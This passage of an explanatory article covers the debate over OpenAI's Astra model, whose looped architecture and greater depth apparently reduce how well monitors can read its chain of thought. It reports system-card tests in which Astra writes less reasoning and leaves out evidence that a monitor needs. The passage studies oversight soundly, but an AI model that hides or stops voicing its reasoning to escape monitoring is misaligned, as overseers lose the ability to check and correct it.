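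The closest thing to a written rule came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (27 January 2026) recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, until methods for interpreting a model's internal computation provide similar insight. The Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. The text is therefore much weaker than a red line, because a developer that gained enough from looping could use looping without contradicting it.

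OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, released in 2023. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also conceded that monitoring written reasoning was fragile and becoming harder, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

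For monitoring, a model's depth matters more than whether its blocks are repeated or separate. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* endorses the argument that a 32-layer model run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. Raschka likewise dismisses looping as a tiny architectural tweak.

A factor of two may not be small. At the growth rate Sheffield and colleagues estimate for open models, depth would normally take three to four years to double. They also think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Outsiders can't work out Astra's absolute depth from the comparison with GPT-4, because GPT-4's design is also secret.

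The LessWrong post cites an estimate, from experiments with open-weight models, that models with 1.3 times as many layers can complete tasks twice as long without written reasoning. If the estimate is right, a model with twice as many layers could complete tasks about six times as long. The researchers have little confidence in the precise number, because the models differed in other ways, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

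Greenblatt replied that Pachocki's statement was compatible with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether Astra could run at a much greater depth with little or no further training, and whether its ability to reason without writing was above the previous trend. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, objected to the whole form of the argument. Experts in circuit complexity had told him that a limit on depth has to be very low to be much use, and he called a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound". His objection would also apply to many ordinary transformers if depth is counted in operations instead of layers. Gemma 3's depth is then in the thousands, far above the logarithmic depths in the conjectures.

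OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying system card called the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The day after the release, Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quoted Greenblatt as saying that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head".

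OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company measured the change under ordinary conditions. After Astra performed a task, a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer or which steps it had taken. The second model received only Astra's written reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything.

When the second model saw only the written reasoning, it did worse for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, in some cases almost nothing, and left out evidence that the second model needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained on some tasks. The second model did better for Astra than for Sol when it saw only actions and answers, but generally did worse when it saw everything.

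OpenAI concludes that Astra seems both less likely to put its reasoning into words and less dependent on doing so. A model that can do more computation between tokens would be expected to depend less on written reasoning, but that doesn't show that looping is the cause. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth could be a significant part of it. OpenAI also wrote that it would not accept further losses in monitoring beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations.

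OpenAI returned to the question on 10 November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), co-written by Pachocki. The researchers report that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, and so does being better at predicting text after the first stage of training. They conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

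This gives architecture a larger role than Pachocki's first reply did, but supports his point that architecture is not the only cause. A cap on opaque serial depth limits how many steps a model can take between tokens, but better training can let a model do more with the same number of steps. Large models trained on general text seem to use fairly little of the depth they have, so their reasoning between tokens could improve a lot without changing the figure that Sheffield and colleagues want companies to publish.
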